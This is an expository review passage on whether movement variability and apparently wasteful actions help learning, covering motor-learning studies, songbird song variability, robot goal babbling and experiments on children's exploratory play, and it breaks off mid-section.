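People vary their movements even when they try not to. Someone who reaches for the same cup twenty times will reach slightly differently each time. Researchers disagree about whether this variation helps people learn.

In *Temporal structure of motor variability is dynamically regulated*, Wu, Miyamoto and colleagues (2014) found that people whose movements varied more in ways that mattered for the task learned faster. The correlations were 0.76 and 0.45 in two experiments, which is high for this kind of research.

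The finding has not held up as a general rule. *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments with 20 people each. In three, people reached for a target without seeing their hand, and in the fourth they pressed on a sensor with a set force. The researchers sometimes shifted the feedback and measured how far people corrected on the next attempt. Each experiment compared a more variable condition with a less variable one. Greater variability went with slower learning in one experiment, faster in another and no clear difference in the other two. When the researchers pooled five earlier studies with 132 participants, the correlation between variability and learning speed was −0.06, or practically zero.

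Their explanation is that whether a variable person learns slowly or quickly depends on where the variability comes from. If a woman can't see clearly where her hand landed, her reaches will vary more, but she will learn slowly, because she is right to correct less after each apparent error when the error may not be real. If instead her arm responds differently from one moment to the next, perhaps because she is tiring, her reaches will also vary more, but she should correct more after each error and so will learn quickly.

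*Predicting explorative motor learning using decision-making and motor noise* makes a related distinction between deliberately trying different actions and failing to repeat the same one. It found that people with more of the second kind of variability, called motor noise, learned much more slowly. Its participants had only a reward signal to guide them. Wu and colleagues' participants could see a shape to trace but were rewarded for tracing a different one, so inaccurate movements could bring them closer to the rewarded shape by accident.

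Deliberately varied practice doesn't always help either. In *Dissociable effects of practice variability on learning motor and timing skills*, nonmusicians learned to play short sequences of notes. Those who practised at more tempos ended up with less consistent movements, and their timing at the final test was no better. In *The online and offline effects of changing movement timing variability during training*, people who had to vary their timing in a finger-tapping exercise improved relatively little. The researchers suspect that the imposed rhythm interfered with the coordination people would have developed on their own. If so, the result is weaker evidence against toddlers' varied practice, because nobody imposes that variety on them.

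All these experiments needed participants who could follow instructions, so their results come from learners much older than toddlers. They also tested narrow skills. A tapping sequence has one correct form, so practising other forms may waste time. A toddler learning to walk has to cope with carpets, slopes and people in her way, so varied practice is more useful to her.

### Birds that vary their songs

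The best evidence that a brain can produce variability for the sake of learning comes from songbirds. A young zebra finch hears an adult's song, sings highly variable versions and gradually settles on a good copy. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, used drugs to switch off a brain area called LMAN in young finches. The birds' songs quickly became much less variable, and the change was reversible. Much of the variability therefore came from a specific circuit rather than from general clumsiness. Birds also need LMAN to learn their songs, according to *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior*.

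Adult birds can also adjust how variable their song is. *Unsupervised Bayesian Ising Approximation for decoding neural activity and other biological dictionaries* reports that male songbirds sing very consistently to a female they are courting and much more variably when alone. When researchers silence LMAN, the solitary song becomes about as consistent as the courtship song. The male therefore explores when alone and exploits during courtship, when a mistake could lose him a mate. In *Adaptive Regulation of Motor Variability*, Dhawale, Miyamoto and colleagues (2019) trained rats to make quick forelimb movements for a reward, and the movements similarly became more variable when the rats were doing badly.

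The finch can vary its song at random because it doesn't need to know in advance which variation will sound better. It compares the results with a song it remembers, and if it didn't keep the better versions, its singing wouldn't improve. *The Role of Variability in Motor Learning* (Dhawale, Smith and Ölveczky, 2017), a review of this research, likewise describes variability as something that can drive learning when it is coupled with reinforcement. For a toddler, staying upright could play the role that the remembered song plays for the finch, though nobody has shown that toddlers' brains add variety to their steps on purpose.

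### Random joints or chosen targets

Roboticists have tested how much a robot arm can learn from purely random movement. In "motor babbling", a robot sets its joints at random and records where its hand ends up. After enough trials, it should be able to work out which joint angles will put its hand at a given target. In *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics*, Rolf, Steil and Gienger (2010) explain why this method fails when an arm has more joints than it needs.

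One problem is that many postures put the hand in the same place, and the average of two correct postures can be wrong. Take an arm with two half-metre segments, and suppose that only the height of the hand matters. If $q_1$ is the angle of the first segment above the horizontal and $q_2$ is the bend at the elbow, the height in metres is

$$h=0.5\sin q_1+0.5\sin(q_1+q_2).$$

The hand is at 0.5 metres when the first segment points straight up and the second is level (90° and −90°), and also when the first is level and the second points straight up (0° and 90°). A learning program that averages these two postures gets 45° and 0°, a straight arm that puts the hand at 0.71 metres.

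The other problem is the number of postures. If each joint has ten positions, an arm with two joints has 100 postures and an arm with 50 joints has $10^{50}$, which is far too many to try.

Rolf and colleagues' alternative is "goal babbling". The robot picks a place to put its hand and tries to get there using its current model of how its arm works, which is probably poor. It then updates the model from what happened along the way, giving more weight to movements that went in the intended direction and to those that moved the hand far with little turning of the joints. This lets the robot settle on one good way of reaching each place and ignore the rest. A simulated one-metre arm with 50 joints learned to control the height of its hand to within about 2 centimetres.

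Rolf, Steil and Gienger (2011) describe a later version in *Online Goal Babbling for rapid bootstrapping of inverse models in high dimensions*, in which a robot learned to reach within a few hundred movements. In *Goal Babbling*, Rolf and Steil report that the number of movements needed rose only slightly as the number of joints increased from 2 to 50. They think babies learn to reach the same way. Newborns who see an interesting object move their arms toward it more often than away from it, long before they can grasp it.

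So acting at random isn't always the best way to learn, and a learner with a complicated body can do much better by pursuing a goal. But goal babbling still uses some randomness. In the 2010 experiments, Rolf and colleagues added a small random disturbance to each attempt, because otherwise the robot could repeat the same mistake forever. Larger disturbances made it learn faster but left it less accurate at the end. With an arm moving in two or three dimensions, they also picked the targets at random.

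Motor babbling can work too. *Neurally Plausible Model of Robot Reaching Inspired by Infant Motor Babbling* (2018) describes a system that used it to control a real robot's arm. *Local Online Motor Babbling* (2019) combines motor babbling with goal babbling in an arm with 10 joints and 24 air-driven muscles. The researchers first put the arm into 2,000 random postures to find out roughly where the hand could go. The robot then learned by goal babbling, and finally made random variations around chosen targets to find other ways of reaching them. Random movement was useful at the start because the robot needed some idea of what it could reach before it could aim for sensible targets.

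A toddler who wanders across a carpet with no destination still has a goal, which is to take steps without falling, so she isn't moving her joints at random. The arm experiments give good reason to doubt that babies learn to control their limbs through random movement, but they don't show that a child needs a destination to learn from a walk.

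## Experiments in which young children choose informative actions

In an experiment, unlike in a playroom film, researchers can control what a child sees of a toy before she plays with it. Four- and five-year-olds play differently depending on whether they saw clear or confounded evidence about how the toy works, and some of them test it as a scientist would. Babies and two-year-olds also make choices that seem aimed at learning, but other explanations are harder to rule out.

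### Two levers, a duck and a puppet

In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) gave 64 preschoolers aged four and five a red box with two levers. One lever made a toy duck pop up, and the other raised a puppet made of drinking straws. Both toys came out of the middle of the box, so children couldn't tell from the toys' positions which lever moved which.

With 16 of the children, the experimenter pressed one lever while the child pressed the other, three times. This evidence was confounded because neither lever was pressed alone. The other 48 children, in three groups, also saw each lever work on its own. The experimenter then set out the red box and a new yellow one and left the child to play for a minute.

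Children usually prefer a new toy, and most of those who had seen the levers work separately reached first for the new yellow box. Children who had seen confounded evidence were equally likely to reach for either box first, but they played longer with the familiar red one.

The children with confounded evidence may have preferred the red box because they had never worked it without the experimenter and wanted a turn. To check this, the experimenter did all the separate presses herself in one of the three comparison groups. The children in this group divided their time about equally between the boxes. Wanting a turn might therefore explain a little of the preference, but these children played with the red box less than the children with confounded evidence did.

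Of the 16 children with confounded evidence, 12 pressed each lever alone at least once, which is enough to find out what each one does. But a child could easily do this without meaning to test anything. Suppose she presses left, right or both at random, each with a probability of one third. The chance that she has pressed each lever alone within $n$ presses is

$$1-2\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n+\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^n,$$

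which comes to 74 per cent after five presses, almost exactly the share of children who did it. On average, the children in the experiment played with each toy for about 28 seconds, which is plenty of time for five presses.

Children who had already seen the answer also pressed each lever alone, though less often. Of the 46 children in the comparison groups whose actions Schulz and Bonawitz could code, 20 did this. The comparison groups also spent less time with the red box, so they had fewer chances to do it.

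A child who picks a confusing toy and plays with it at random will often find out how it works. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011) made this point in *Where science starts* and designed an experiment to distinguish random play from a real test.

### Beads on a machine

Cook and colleagues needed an action that children would rarely perform unless they had something to find out. They tested 60 children, aged about four and a half on average, with a machine that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. The experimenter actually controlled the machine with a hidden switch.

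The experimenter first put four plastic beads on the machine, one at a time. All four set off the machine for 20 of the children, but only two did for the other 40. She then brought out two new pairs of beads, one that could be pulled apart and one that was glued together. Each pair set off the machine. She said, "I wonder what makes the machine go?" and left the child to play for a minute.

A child who has seen every bead work has little reason to doubt the new ones, but if she has seen half of them fail, she can't tell whether both beads in a new pair work or only one when the pair works. If she thought beforehand that each new bead had an even chance of working, she can expect to gain 0.92 bits of information by testing one bead alone and none by testing the pair again. If she was 95 per cent sure of each bead, she can expect to gain only 0.28 bits by testing one alone.

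Of the 40 children who had seen beads fail, 19 pulled the loose pair apart and tried each bead on the machine by itself. Only one of the other 20 children did this, and 13 of those 20 never pulled the pair apart. The researchers also sorted the play into seven kinds of activity, such as playing with the machine alone. Each group averaged about four kinds, so the children who had seen beads fail weren't simply busier.

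All the children had watched the experimenter test beads one at a time, so the 19 could have been copying what they saw. In a second experiment, Cook and colleagues gave 40 more children only the glued pair. To test one bead, a child now had to stand the pair on end so that the other bead didn't touch the machine. No adult had shown the children how to do this, and the researchers hadn't thought of it until some children did it in a pilot. Again, nearly half of the children who had seen beads fail tested a bead this way, and almost none of the others did.

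| Experiment | Action that answers the question | Children with something to find out | Children who had seen or could assume the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levers (Schulz and Bonawitz) | Press each lever alone | 12 of 16 | 20 of 46 |
| Loose beads (Cook and colleagues) | Test each bead alone | 19 of 40 | 1 of 20 |
| Glued beads (Cook and colleagues) | Touch the machine with each end | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

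The lever experiment has the highest success rate, but the bead experiments are much better evidence of hypothesis testing, because children in them hardly ever performed the decisive action without a reason to.

Still, more than half of the children who had a reason to run the test didn't complete it within the minute. Trying only one bead didn't count as completing it, even though a child whose bead failed could infer that the other one worked. Some of the children who "failed" may therefore have found out what they wanted to know. Cook and colleagues had predicted that children would repeat themselves and mix informative actions with other play rather than experiment methodically, and that adding more variables could easily make the task too hard for them.

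### Shaking a box

If children explore like scientists, they should explore longer when an answer is harder to get. Siegel and colleagues, who also ran the pencil and pillow experiment described earlier, tested this with 96 children aged four to eight. They showed each child two tubes of marbles, with three in one and six in the other, for example. Out of the child's sight, the experimenter put the marbles from one tube into a box. The child could shake the box for as long as she liked before saying which tube the marbles came from.

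To predict how hard each pair of numbers would be, the researchers treated the sound of $m$ marbles as a noisy signal centred on $\log m$. The ease of telling $l$ marbles from $m$ is then

$$d'=\frac{|\log l-\log m|}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. Only the ratio between the numbers matters. Telling one marble from seven, for example, is 2.8 times as easy as telling three from six, because log 7 is 2.8 times log 2.

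Across 16 pairs of numbers, the children's average exploration time had a correlation of 0.95 with the predicted difficulty. Of the 96 children, 77 tended to explore longer when the pair was harder. The number of marbles actually in the box didn't affect how long they explored, so they weren't exploring longer just because they enjoyed a louder rattle.

It is less clear how the children judged the difficulty. Siegel and colleagues think that children compare the sound they hear with one they imagine, but acknowledge that simpler rules, based only on the difference or the ratio between the two numbers, also fit the times well. A child could look at the tubes, expect a hard problem and take longer over it. Either way, she matches her effort to the difficulty of the question, which Jacqueline Piaget didn't seem to do with her stick. But the box offered only one obvious action, so these results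 show that children adjust how long they explore, and provide little evidence about whether they pick the right action.

The other 64 children in the study did have a choice. In one version, 24 four- and five-year-olds had to find a small plastic elephant. They knew that one box might hold a large elephant instead, and the other a small pig. Both boxes made the same sound, and 79 per cent of the children picked the one where the alternative would have sounded different. Most children in a separate group thought the small elephant and the pig were the less similar pair, so the children choosing a box weren't just picking the pair that looked less alike.

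### Babies and impossible events

Babies look longer at events that seem impossible to adults, and many psychologists take this as a sign of surprise. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) studied what babies do next. In one experiment, 40 infants aged 11 months saw a toy do something either normal or apparently impossible. In one of the apparently impossible events, a toy rolled down a ramp and behind a screen. When the experimenter lifted the screen, the toy was on the far side of a solid wall. In another, she pushed a toy off the edge of a surface, and it didn't fall. Each infant then had a minute to play with the toy they had seen and a new one.

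Infants who had seen an impossible event preferred the toy involved, while those who had seen a normal event showed no preference between the toys. Infants tended to bang a toy that had apparently passed through a wall, and to drop one that had hovered in the air. Stahl and Feigenson regard this as hypothesis testing, since banging a toy tests whether it is solid and dropping it tests whether it falls.

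Only ten infants saw each version of each event. The shift toward banging was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the shift toward dropping narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.056). The infants may also have been trying to make the surprising event happen again, without wondering about its cause. For example, a baby who has seen a car hang in the air might let go of it to see it hang there again.

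Surprise might also just make babies try more things. *Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* argues this about infants who bang or finger an object when its properties change. They needn't know beforehand which action is informative. The change may set off a burst of varied actions, as unexpected changes do in rats, and the infants may gradually learn which ones are useful. This could explain why surprised babies explore more, but not easily why they would bang objects after one event and drop them after the other.

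The same laboratory later found better evidence that surprised infants are looking for an explanation. *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* (Perez and Feigenson, 2022) first repeated the wall event with 46 infants of about 11 months, then gave them half a minute with the toy from the event and a new one. Infants who had seen the impossible version explored the toy from the event for 3.8 seconds longer than the new one, while those who had seen the normal version explored both equally.

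Another 20 infants saw the impossible version, and the experimenter then turned the wall around to reveal a large hole. These infants no longer preferred the toy. A further 20 showed no preference either, though this time the difference from the infants who had seen no hole was only borderline (p = 0.05). Infants looked at the wall for about as long whether or not it had a hole, and those who looked longer lost more interest in the toy only when there was a hole. This suggests that the odd-looking wall didn't simply make them forget about the toy.

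Perez and Feigenson timed how long the infants explored and didn't compare banging with dropping. Their results therefore confirm that 11-month-olds are drawn to a surprising toy. The more striking claim, that infants choose an action to suit the surprise, still rests on the 40 infants in the 2015 experiment. Perez and Feigenson also cite Sim and Xu, who found that 13-month-olds explored a box of many-coloured balls for longer if an apparently random handful from it had all been one colour.

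*How is children's exploratory play influenced by evidence conflicting with their theory?* (van Schijndel and Raijmakers, 2010) describes an experiment in which older children, aged 6 and 7, were more likely to play with a balance toy if they had seen evidence against their own theory of balancing.

Psychologists still disagree about what surprises babies. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, some think that infants look longer at impossible events only because of the events' visual appearance. Bremner and colleagues found that 4-month-olds didn't look longer at a ball that had apparently got past a wall, and preferred to look at a ball in a new place. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend the standard interpretation, partly because of the exploration experiments. Those experiments don't directly conflict with Bremner's results, since babies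 can learn a lot about walls between 4 and 11 months.

### "All by yourself"

Toddlers may also explore to find out about themselves. Fascendini, Zhao and Vélez tested this in *Are two-year-olds intrinsically motivated to explore their own competence?* (2025), with 49 children aged 27 to 31 months, each playing with a parent. The toys came in pairs, such as a lock with a key and a game of moving pompoms with a spoon. With one toy in each pair, parent and child took turns, so the child found out how well she could manage it. With the other, the parent guided her hand, so any success could have been the parent's doing rather than her own. The experimenter then put out both toys and told the child she could play with them all by herself.

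The toddlers went first to the toy with the confounded evidence in 62 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They probably weren't avoiding a toy that had frustrated them, because those who chose the other toy first hadn't done significantly better with it.

The main problem is that the toddlers had already worked one toy on their own, so they might have preferred the other for its novelty. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge this and have started to test it by varying how hard the toys are. A toddler who wants to know what she can do should care more about trying a difficult lock alone than a rattle. In a pilot, 11 toddlers went first to the toy with the confounded evidence in 60 per cent of trials when the toys were easy and in 82 per cent when they were harder. With only about 11 choices at each level of difficulty, the difference could easily be due to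 chance.

This design is better than the one with levers in one respect, because choosing a toy is almost the same as running the test. A child can play with a two-lever box for a minute without finding out which lever moves the duck, but any serious attempt to open a lock shows her whether she can open it. If Fascendini and colleagues are right, adults will mistake some informative trials for wasted ones. A toddler who jumps into a puddle for the tenth time may have nothing left to learn about puddles but still be finding out how far she can jump.

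A child who is curious about her own abilities still has to choose among the many things she can't yet do. She could follow her learning progress, which means sticking with whatever she is currently getting better at. This would steer her away from things she has already mastered and things nobody can get better at, such as guessing coin tosses. A child who simply sought out uncertainty might keep guessing coin tosses forever.

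Some evidence fits this idea. Fascendini and colleagues cite research by Leonard and colleagues in which preschoolers persisted with a challenge when they saw their performance improve. Siegel and colleagues cite experiments in which infants paid most attention to sequences that were neither too simple nor too complex. But a child who is improving also succeeds more often, and she may persist because she enjoys success. To separate the effect of improvement from that of success, an experimenter would have to offer her one game she plays well without improving and another she plays badly but is quickly getting better at.

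### What children do first

In all these experiments, the child can easily tell what there is to find out. She has one or two toys in front of her, an adult has usually just shown her something puzzling, and in the bead experiments the adult wonders aloud about it. But the toddlers whom Herzberg and colleagues filmed at home had many objects around them, and nobody told them which were worth investigating. Many of the preschoolers in these experiments were also visitors to science or children's museums, where they may have been especially ready to explore.

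Even with this help, children often start with something else. About half of the children who had seen confounded evidence about the levers reached for the other box first, and the toddlers in Fascendini's study began with the less informative toy in 38 per cent of trials.

In *Children's exploration as a window into their causal learning*, Bridgers, Wang and Buchsbaum (2019) compared what children know with what they try first. They showed 77 four- and five-year-olds a music machine and two blocks. For about half of the children, one block set off the machine six times out of six and the other never did. For the rest, one block worked two times out of three and the other two times out of six. The experimenter asked each child which block was better, then left the child to play. From then on, the machine stayed silent whatever the child did.

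Of the 68 children who put a block on the machine, 63 had correctly named the better one, but only 46 tried it first. The other 22 began with the worse block, and half of them had seen it fail every time. The researchers suggest that some children wanted to understand why it didn't work, or to see whether they could make it work. If so, their exploration was directed. But a child who chose partly at random would sometimes do the same, and one first move per child isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

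After the machine fell silent, children who had seen a perfectly reliable block tried more kinds of new action than those who had seen unreliable blocks, 2.1 on average against 1.4. For example, 21 of 33 turned a block over to try another side, compared with 10 of 35 in the other group. The children who had seen unreliable blocks kept trying for longer, 66 seconds against 49, and divided their attempts more evenly between the blocks.

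If a block has always worked and suddenly doesn't, the child may be using it wrongly, so it makes sense to try another way. If it only ever worked two times out of three, it may well work next time, so repeating the same action is reasonable. But the children could have varied their actions without testing explanations. The rats that Dhawale and colleagues trained also varied their movements more when they were doing badly, presumably without any theory of what had gone wrong. To show that the children were testing explanations, Bridgers and colleagues would have to match particular actions to particular explanations, but too few children tried any one action for them to do that.

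## Why children also run trials that look wasteful

Some four-year-olds can work out which of two beads sets off a machine, but children twice their age often run experiments that can't answer the question. They change several things at once or repeat whatever gave a good result. Most of the evidence comes from schoolchildren aged seven and over, because researchers wanted to know how to teach science.

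### Testing a spring

Chen and Klahr (1999), in *All Other Things Being Equal*, studied a skill called the control of variables, which means changing one thing and keeping everything else the same to find out whether that thing matters. They tested 87 children in second, third and fourth grade. In one task, a child had to find out whether a spring's length affects how far it stretches. She had two heavy weights, two light ones and eight springs, which were long or short, wide or narrow, and made of thick or thin wire. She chose two springs, hung a weight on each and watched them stretch. A good test used a long spring and a short one of the same width and wire, with equally heavy weights on both. Other children started with balls on ramps or objects sinking in water.

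Suppose a child makes sure that one spring is long and the other short, but otherwise chooses blindly. One in four of the springs she could pick as the second will match the first in width and wire, and one in three of the remaining weights will match the weight she has already hung. Her chance of a good test is therefore one in twelve, or 8 per cent. Before any teaching, the children did much better than this, but even the fourth graders ran a good test less than half of the time:

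| Grade (average age) | Changed only the feature in question | Changed other features too | Didn't change the feature in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (7 years 10 months) | 26% | 47% | 27% |
| Third (9 years) | 34% | 53% | 13% |
| Fourth (9 years 9 months) | 48% | 41% | 11% |

The last column covers tests such as comparing two long springs to find out about length. No result could have answered the question.

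A short lesson on fair comparisons helped the children, but just answering questions about their tests didn't. One likely reason is that the springs stretch whether or not the comparison is fair, so the child gets no sign that anything is wrong with her test. Many adults have trouble too. Chen and Klahr report that *Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition* (Kuhn, Garcia-Mila and colleagues, 1995) found that after 20 sessions over ten weeks, fewer than 25 per cent of fourth graders' conclusions were valid, and fewer than 75 per cent of adults' were.

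Younger children often don't notice that they have something left to find out. Moeller, Sodian and Sobel (2022), in *Developmental Trajectories in Diagnostic Reasoning*, showed 57 children aged three to six a stick of four glued bricks that lit up a box. The children had already learned that some bricks light the box and others don't. When asked if they could know for sure which bricks in the stick worked, they recognised that they couldn't in only 39 per cent of trials. A child who thinks she knows the answer has no reason to run a test, so what she does next may look aimless to an adult who knows the question is still open.

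The same children were a little better at choosing a test. In one version, a stick of two bricks lit the box, and the experimenter wanted to know whether the top brick worked. The better test was a stick with the same bottom brick and a new top one. If the box stayed dark, the bottom brick didn't work, so the original top brick had to. The children chose this stick in 66 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. But those who chose the better test were no more likely than the others to conclude that the top brick worked. Some of them may have picked the stick only because it looked more like the original.

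### The honey cake

Children and adults also like to repeat actions that worked and that they expect to work again. Psychologists call this positive testing. In Tschirgi's influential 1980 experiment, people heard about a baker who made a good cake with honey, wheat flour and butterfat, and who thought that only the honey made the difference. People could test this idea by replacing only the honey, or by keeping the honey and replacing the rest. They preferred to keep the honey. When the story was about a bad cake, they preferred to replace it. Tschirgi considered replacing only the honey the only informative test, so people seemed to care more about getting a good cake than about finding out what caused it.

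Lapidow and Walker (2022), in *Clarifying the Causal Logic of a Classic Control of Variables Task*, argue that the experiment doesn't show this. The baker thought that the honey mattered and that the flour and fat didn't. Replacing the honey tests the first belief, and keeping it while replacing the other ingredients tests the second. Both tests are hard to interpret, because the new ingredients might affect the cake.

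Lapidow and Walker gave 42 second graders and 35 fourth graders a version without these problems. A toy lit up when each of its three slots held a block, and it also played music if at least one block was a "blicket". The children knew that blue blocks were blickets and yellow ones weren't. Three white blocks of unknown type then made the toy play music, and a cartoon character guessed that only the square one was a blicket. For each part of this guess, the children chose between two tests. They could replace the relevant white blocks with blue ones, which guaranteed music but couldn't teach them anything, or with yellow ones, which were informative but might leave the toy silent. Among second graders, 62 per cent chose the informative test both times, as did 69 per cent of fourth graders, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

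So most children of this age will risk losing a pleasant result to get an informative one. But they only had to choose between two tests that an adult had designed, which is much easier than building one from eight springs. Lapidow and Walker also left it to later experiments to test whether people keep the honey because they have noticed both parts of the baker's idea.

When young children have to design their own tests, they often choose ones that produce a big effect. Moeller and colleagues describe an experiment by McCormack and others in which children aged five to nine had to work out how the parts of a system affected each other. The younger ones often acted on the part that set off the most others, which can leave it unclear how the parts are connected. For example, if part A sets off both B and C, A may set off C directly or through B.

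### When most switches do nothing

Changing many things at once can be the best strategy if few of them matter. Suppose a box has eight switches, only one of which works, and a light comes on when that switch is on. A child who starts by trying one switch can expect to gain 0.54 bits of information, because she already expects the light to stay off. If she turns on four, she gains 1 bit, because she learns which half contains the working switch. She can then test two of the remaining four, and then one of the remaining two, so she always finds the switch in three tests.

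If she tries one at a time, she may find it on her first test or need as many as seven. After seven tests, she knows the answer even if all of them failed. The average is

$$\frac{1+2+3+4+5+6+7+7}{8}=4.375 \text{ tests}.$$

Now suppose seven switches work and she has to find the broken one. If she turns on two or more, the light always comes on, so testing four at once gives her 0 bits. She has to try them one at a time.

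Often she won't know how many switches work. If each works with probability $p$, regardless of the others, and she turns on $k$ of them, the light stays off with probability $(1-p)^k$. Her test is most informative when that probability is closest to one half. If $p$ is one in eight, she should start with five switches, and if $p$ is one half, she should start with one.

Bramley, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Children’s failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, gave 104 children aged 7 to 13 a real box with six switches. They told some of the children that only one switch worked and the rest that only one was broken. Each test cost a token, and children who found the right switch could exchange their remaining tokens for 50 euro cents each. The children's first tests varied with what they were looking for:

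| Age | Turned on several switches when only one worked | Turned on several switches when only one was broken |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | 9 of 24 (38%) | 6 of 29 (21%) |
| 10 to 13 | 17 of 28 (61%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |

The children therefore took some account of how common causes were. But this doesn't explain why younger children are worse at controlling variables, because the younger children here more often tried one switch at a time. Turning on several switches was also an inefficient way to look for a broken one, yet 39 per cent of the older children began that way. Bramley and colleagues suggest that testing many things at once is a useful habit because most things in the world have no effect on a given outcome. If so, some children may have carried the habit into a game where it couldn't work.

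If a long, wide spring stretches further than a short, narrow one, the child still doesn't know whether length matters, because the widths also differ. She might choose this comparison if she had a different question in mind, such as which spring stretches most. *Is Developing Scientific Thinking All About Learning to Control Variables?* (Kuhn and Dean, 2005) reports that suggesting one factor to focus on affected how well low-achieving sixth graders controlled the others. But Chen and Klahr also told the children in their study which feature to test, and these children, who were younger than the sixth graders, still often set up the wrong comparison.

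### Doing it again

A child who repeats an action that worked may be checking that it works every time. As the example with two levers showed, a repeat is informative for anyone who suspects that a toy is unreliable. Children can also have good reason to keep testing things that fail.

In *Word, thought, and deed*, Schulz, Standing and Bonawitz showed 32 three- and four-year-olds five blocks called "blickets" that stuck to a magnetic board. The experimenter then poured out ten more blocks, none of which would stick, and called them "blickets" with half of the children and "dax" with the other half. She then left the children to play. All 16 children who heard the old name tried to stick up more than one of the new blocks, but 8 of the 16 who heard the new name tried only one. Both groups played for about the same amount of time.

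Children in the first group had been led to expect that blickets stick, so each failure was a surprise. An adult who saw only this group would have thought they were trying one useless block after another. Schulz and colleagues point out that several motives could explain why the children kept going. They may have still expected the next blicket to stick, for example, or wanted to know what was different about the ones that didn't. In either case, they had something to learn from the next block.

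It is harder to explain why a child would repeat an action when she is sure of the result. Perhaps she enjoys being in control. Researchers in artificial intelligence measure control with a quantity called empowerment, which is based on how much an agent's choice of action determines the outcome. If $A$ is the action and $O$ the outcome, the measure is

$$I(A;O)=H(O)-H(O\mid A).$$

The first term is how varied the outcomes are, and the second is how uncertain they remain once the action is known. If a child uses every setting equally often, an on-off switch gives her 1 bit of control and a dimmer with eight brightness levels gives her 3 bits. A dial that sets the brightness at random gives her none, even if it is exciting to watch. Once she understands the dimmer, turning it again gives her no new information about how it works, but she still has 3 bits of control over it. A child who liked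 control for its own sake might therefore keep playing with it.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that children look for this kind of control and learn about causes by doing so. Some of their best evidence comes from babies. In the 1970s, Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to babies' feet, and babies as young as three months kicked to make the mobile move. In other experiments, babies who could work a mobile or lights by turning their heads kept doing so even when they had stopped watching, apart from a quick glance to check the result. They smiled and cooed when their own actions had an effect, but not when the same thing happened independently of them. In a more recent experiment, babies alternated between kicking and lying still, which made the mobile move less but let them see what difference their kicks made.

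Yiu and colleagues also tested 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults with three machines on a screen. Each machine turned a star into a new one. With the first machine, larger slots produced larger stars. The second always produced stars of the same size, and the third produced stars of random sizes. If the three original slots are used equally often, the first machine gives 1.58 bits of control and the others give none.

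When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 49 per cent of the children chose the controllable one with varied results, and 20 per cent chose the random one. When asked which they would keep to play with, 31 per cent chose the controllable one, and the children's choices split about evenly between the three machines. Adults also chose the controllable one less often for play (59 per cent) than for work (75 per cent).

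The results show that children recognise a controllable machine and want one when they have something to make. But if they play mainly to gain control, they should also have preferred it for play. Perhaps they enjoyed not knowing what the random machine would do, or had no clear preference. The researchers asked only which machine the children would keep, so we don't know whether they would have gone on using the controllable one after mastering it. The babies with mobiles are better evidence about repetition.

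### Making things harder than necessary

Psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz argue that children put in unnecessary effort when they play, although they act efficiently when they have a practical goal. A girl who needs her ball back will walk straight to it, but in a game she may hop there or step only on the dark tiles. This wastes effort if she only wants the ball, but she may want to see whether she can do it. She might also learn something about the floor or her balance that she wouldn't have learned by walking.

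In the experiment with star machines, children chose differently for work and for play, which fits this idea, though a child loses nothing by keeping a random machine. The idea would also explain why toddlers take winding routes across a carpet but feel their way carefully onto a narrow bridge.

This explanation fits almost any odd behaviour too easily, because we can always suppose that the child has set herself a private challenge. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which effort is needless, and check that the same child avoids it when she has a practical goal. The explanation also does little to account for the bad experiments at the start of this section. The children in Chen and Klahr's study had a clear question to answer, and those who turned on several switches to find a broken one were even paying for their tests.

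### Actions the child hasn't thought of

A toddler who wants to open a jar may not know that lids can twist. She can't choose between twisting and pulling until she has thought of both, so any calculation of which action would teach her more will leave out twisting.

*First “Where” and then “How”* (Ossmy, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes how children learn to open containers. Toddlers turn or bang the whole container, or squash the sides of a pouch. Older children go straight to the edge of the lid or to the zip. They twist the lid back and forth, and eventually learn to keep turning it to the left. Handling a jar can lead a child to the lid and let her feel that it moves, even if banging it looks useless.

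To study this more precisely, the researchers gave 47 children aged 24 to 56 months a tablet game in which a cartoon animal was shut in a cabinet. The lock looked like a button but opened only if the child put a finger on its centre, slid it a short way in the right direction and let go. Children had 20 seconds per trial. After six trials, the correct direction reversed.

The children opened the lock in 57 per cent of trials, and older children succeeded much more often (correlation 0.77). In failed trials, older children touched the screen more often than younger ones, so extra touches weren't a sign of immaturity. When the direction reversed, the children succeeded less often and didn't carry over what they had learned about exploring the first lock.

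The researchers sorted touches into three areas and four kinds of action, which makes 12 combinations, and report that children first learned where to act and then how. Learning in this order can take fewer tries. If a child can tell when she has found the right area, as she can when a lid wobbles, she needs at most three tries to find it and four more to find the action, for a total of seven instead of 12.

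They call this "hypothesis-driven" exploration, but their evidence for that is weak. They counted a child as having a hypothesis about where to act if more than two-thirds of her touches in a trial were in one area, and a hypothesis about how to act if more than three-quarters were of one kind. A child who kept pressing the lock out of habit would count as having both. The game shows that children's touches become more focused with age, but not that children are comparing explanations of how the lock works.

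Even younger children try new actions when one fails. Solby, Radovanovic and Sommerville (2021), in *A New Look at Infant Problem-Solving*, reanalysed videos of 96 infants aged 18 months. Each infant had watched an experimenter try to get a toy by pulling a rope attached to the toy's box. She succeeded easily in front of some infants, succeeded after a struggle in front of others, and failed in front of the rest. Each infant then had three turns with a box that was secretly stuck to the table.

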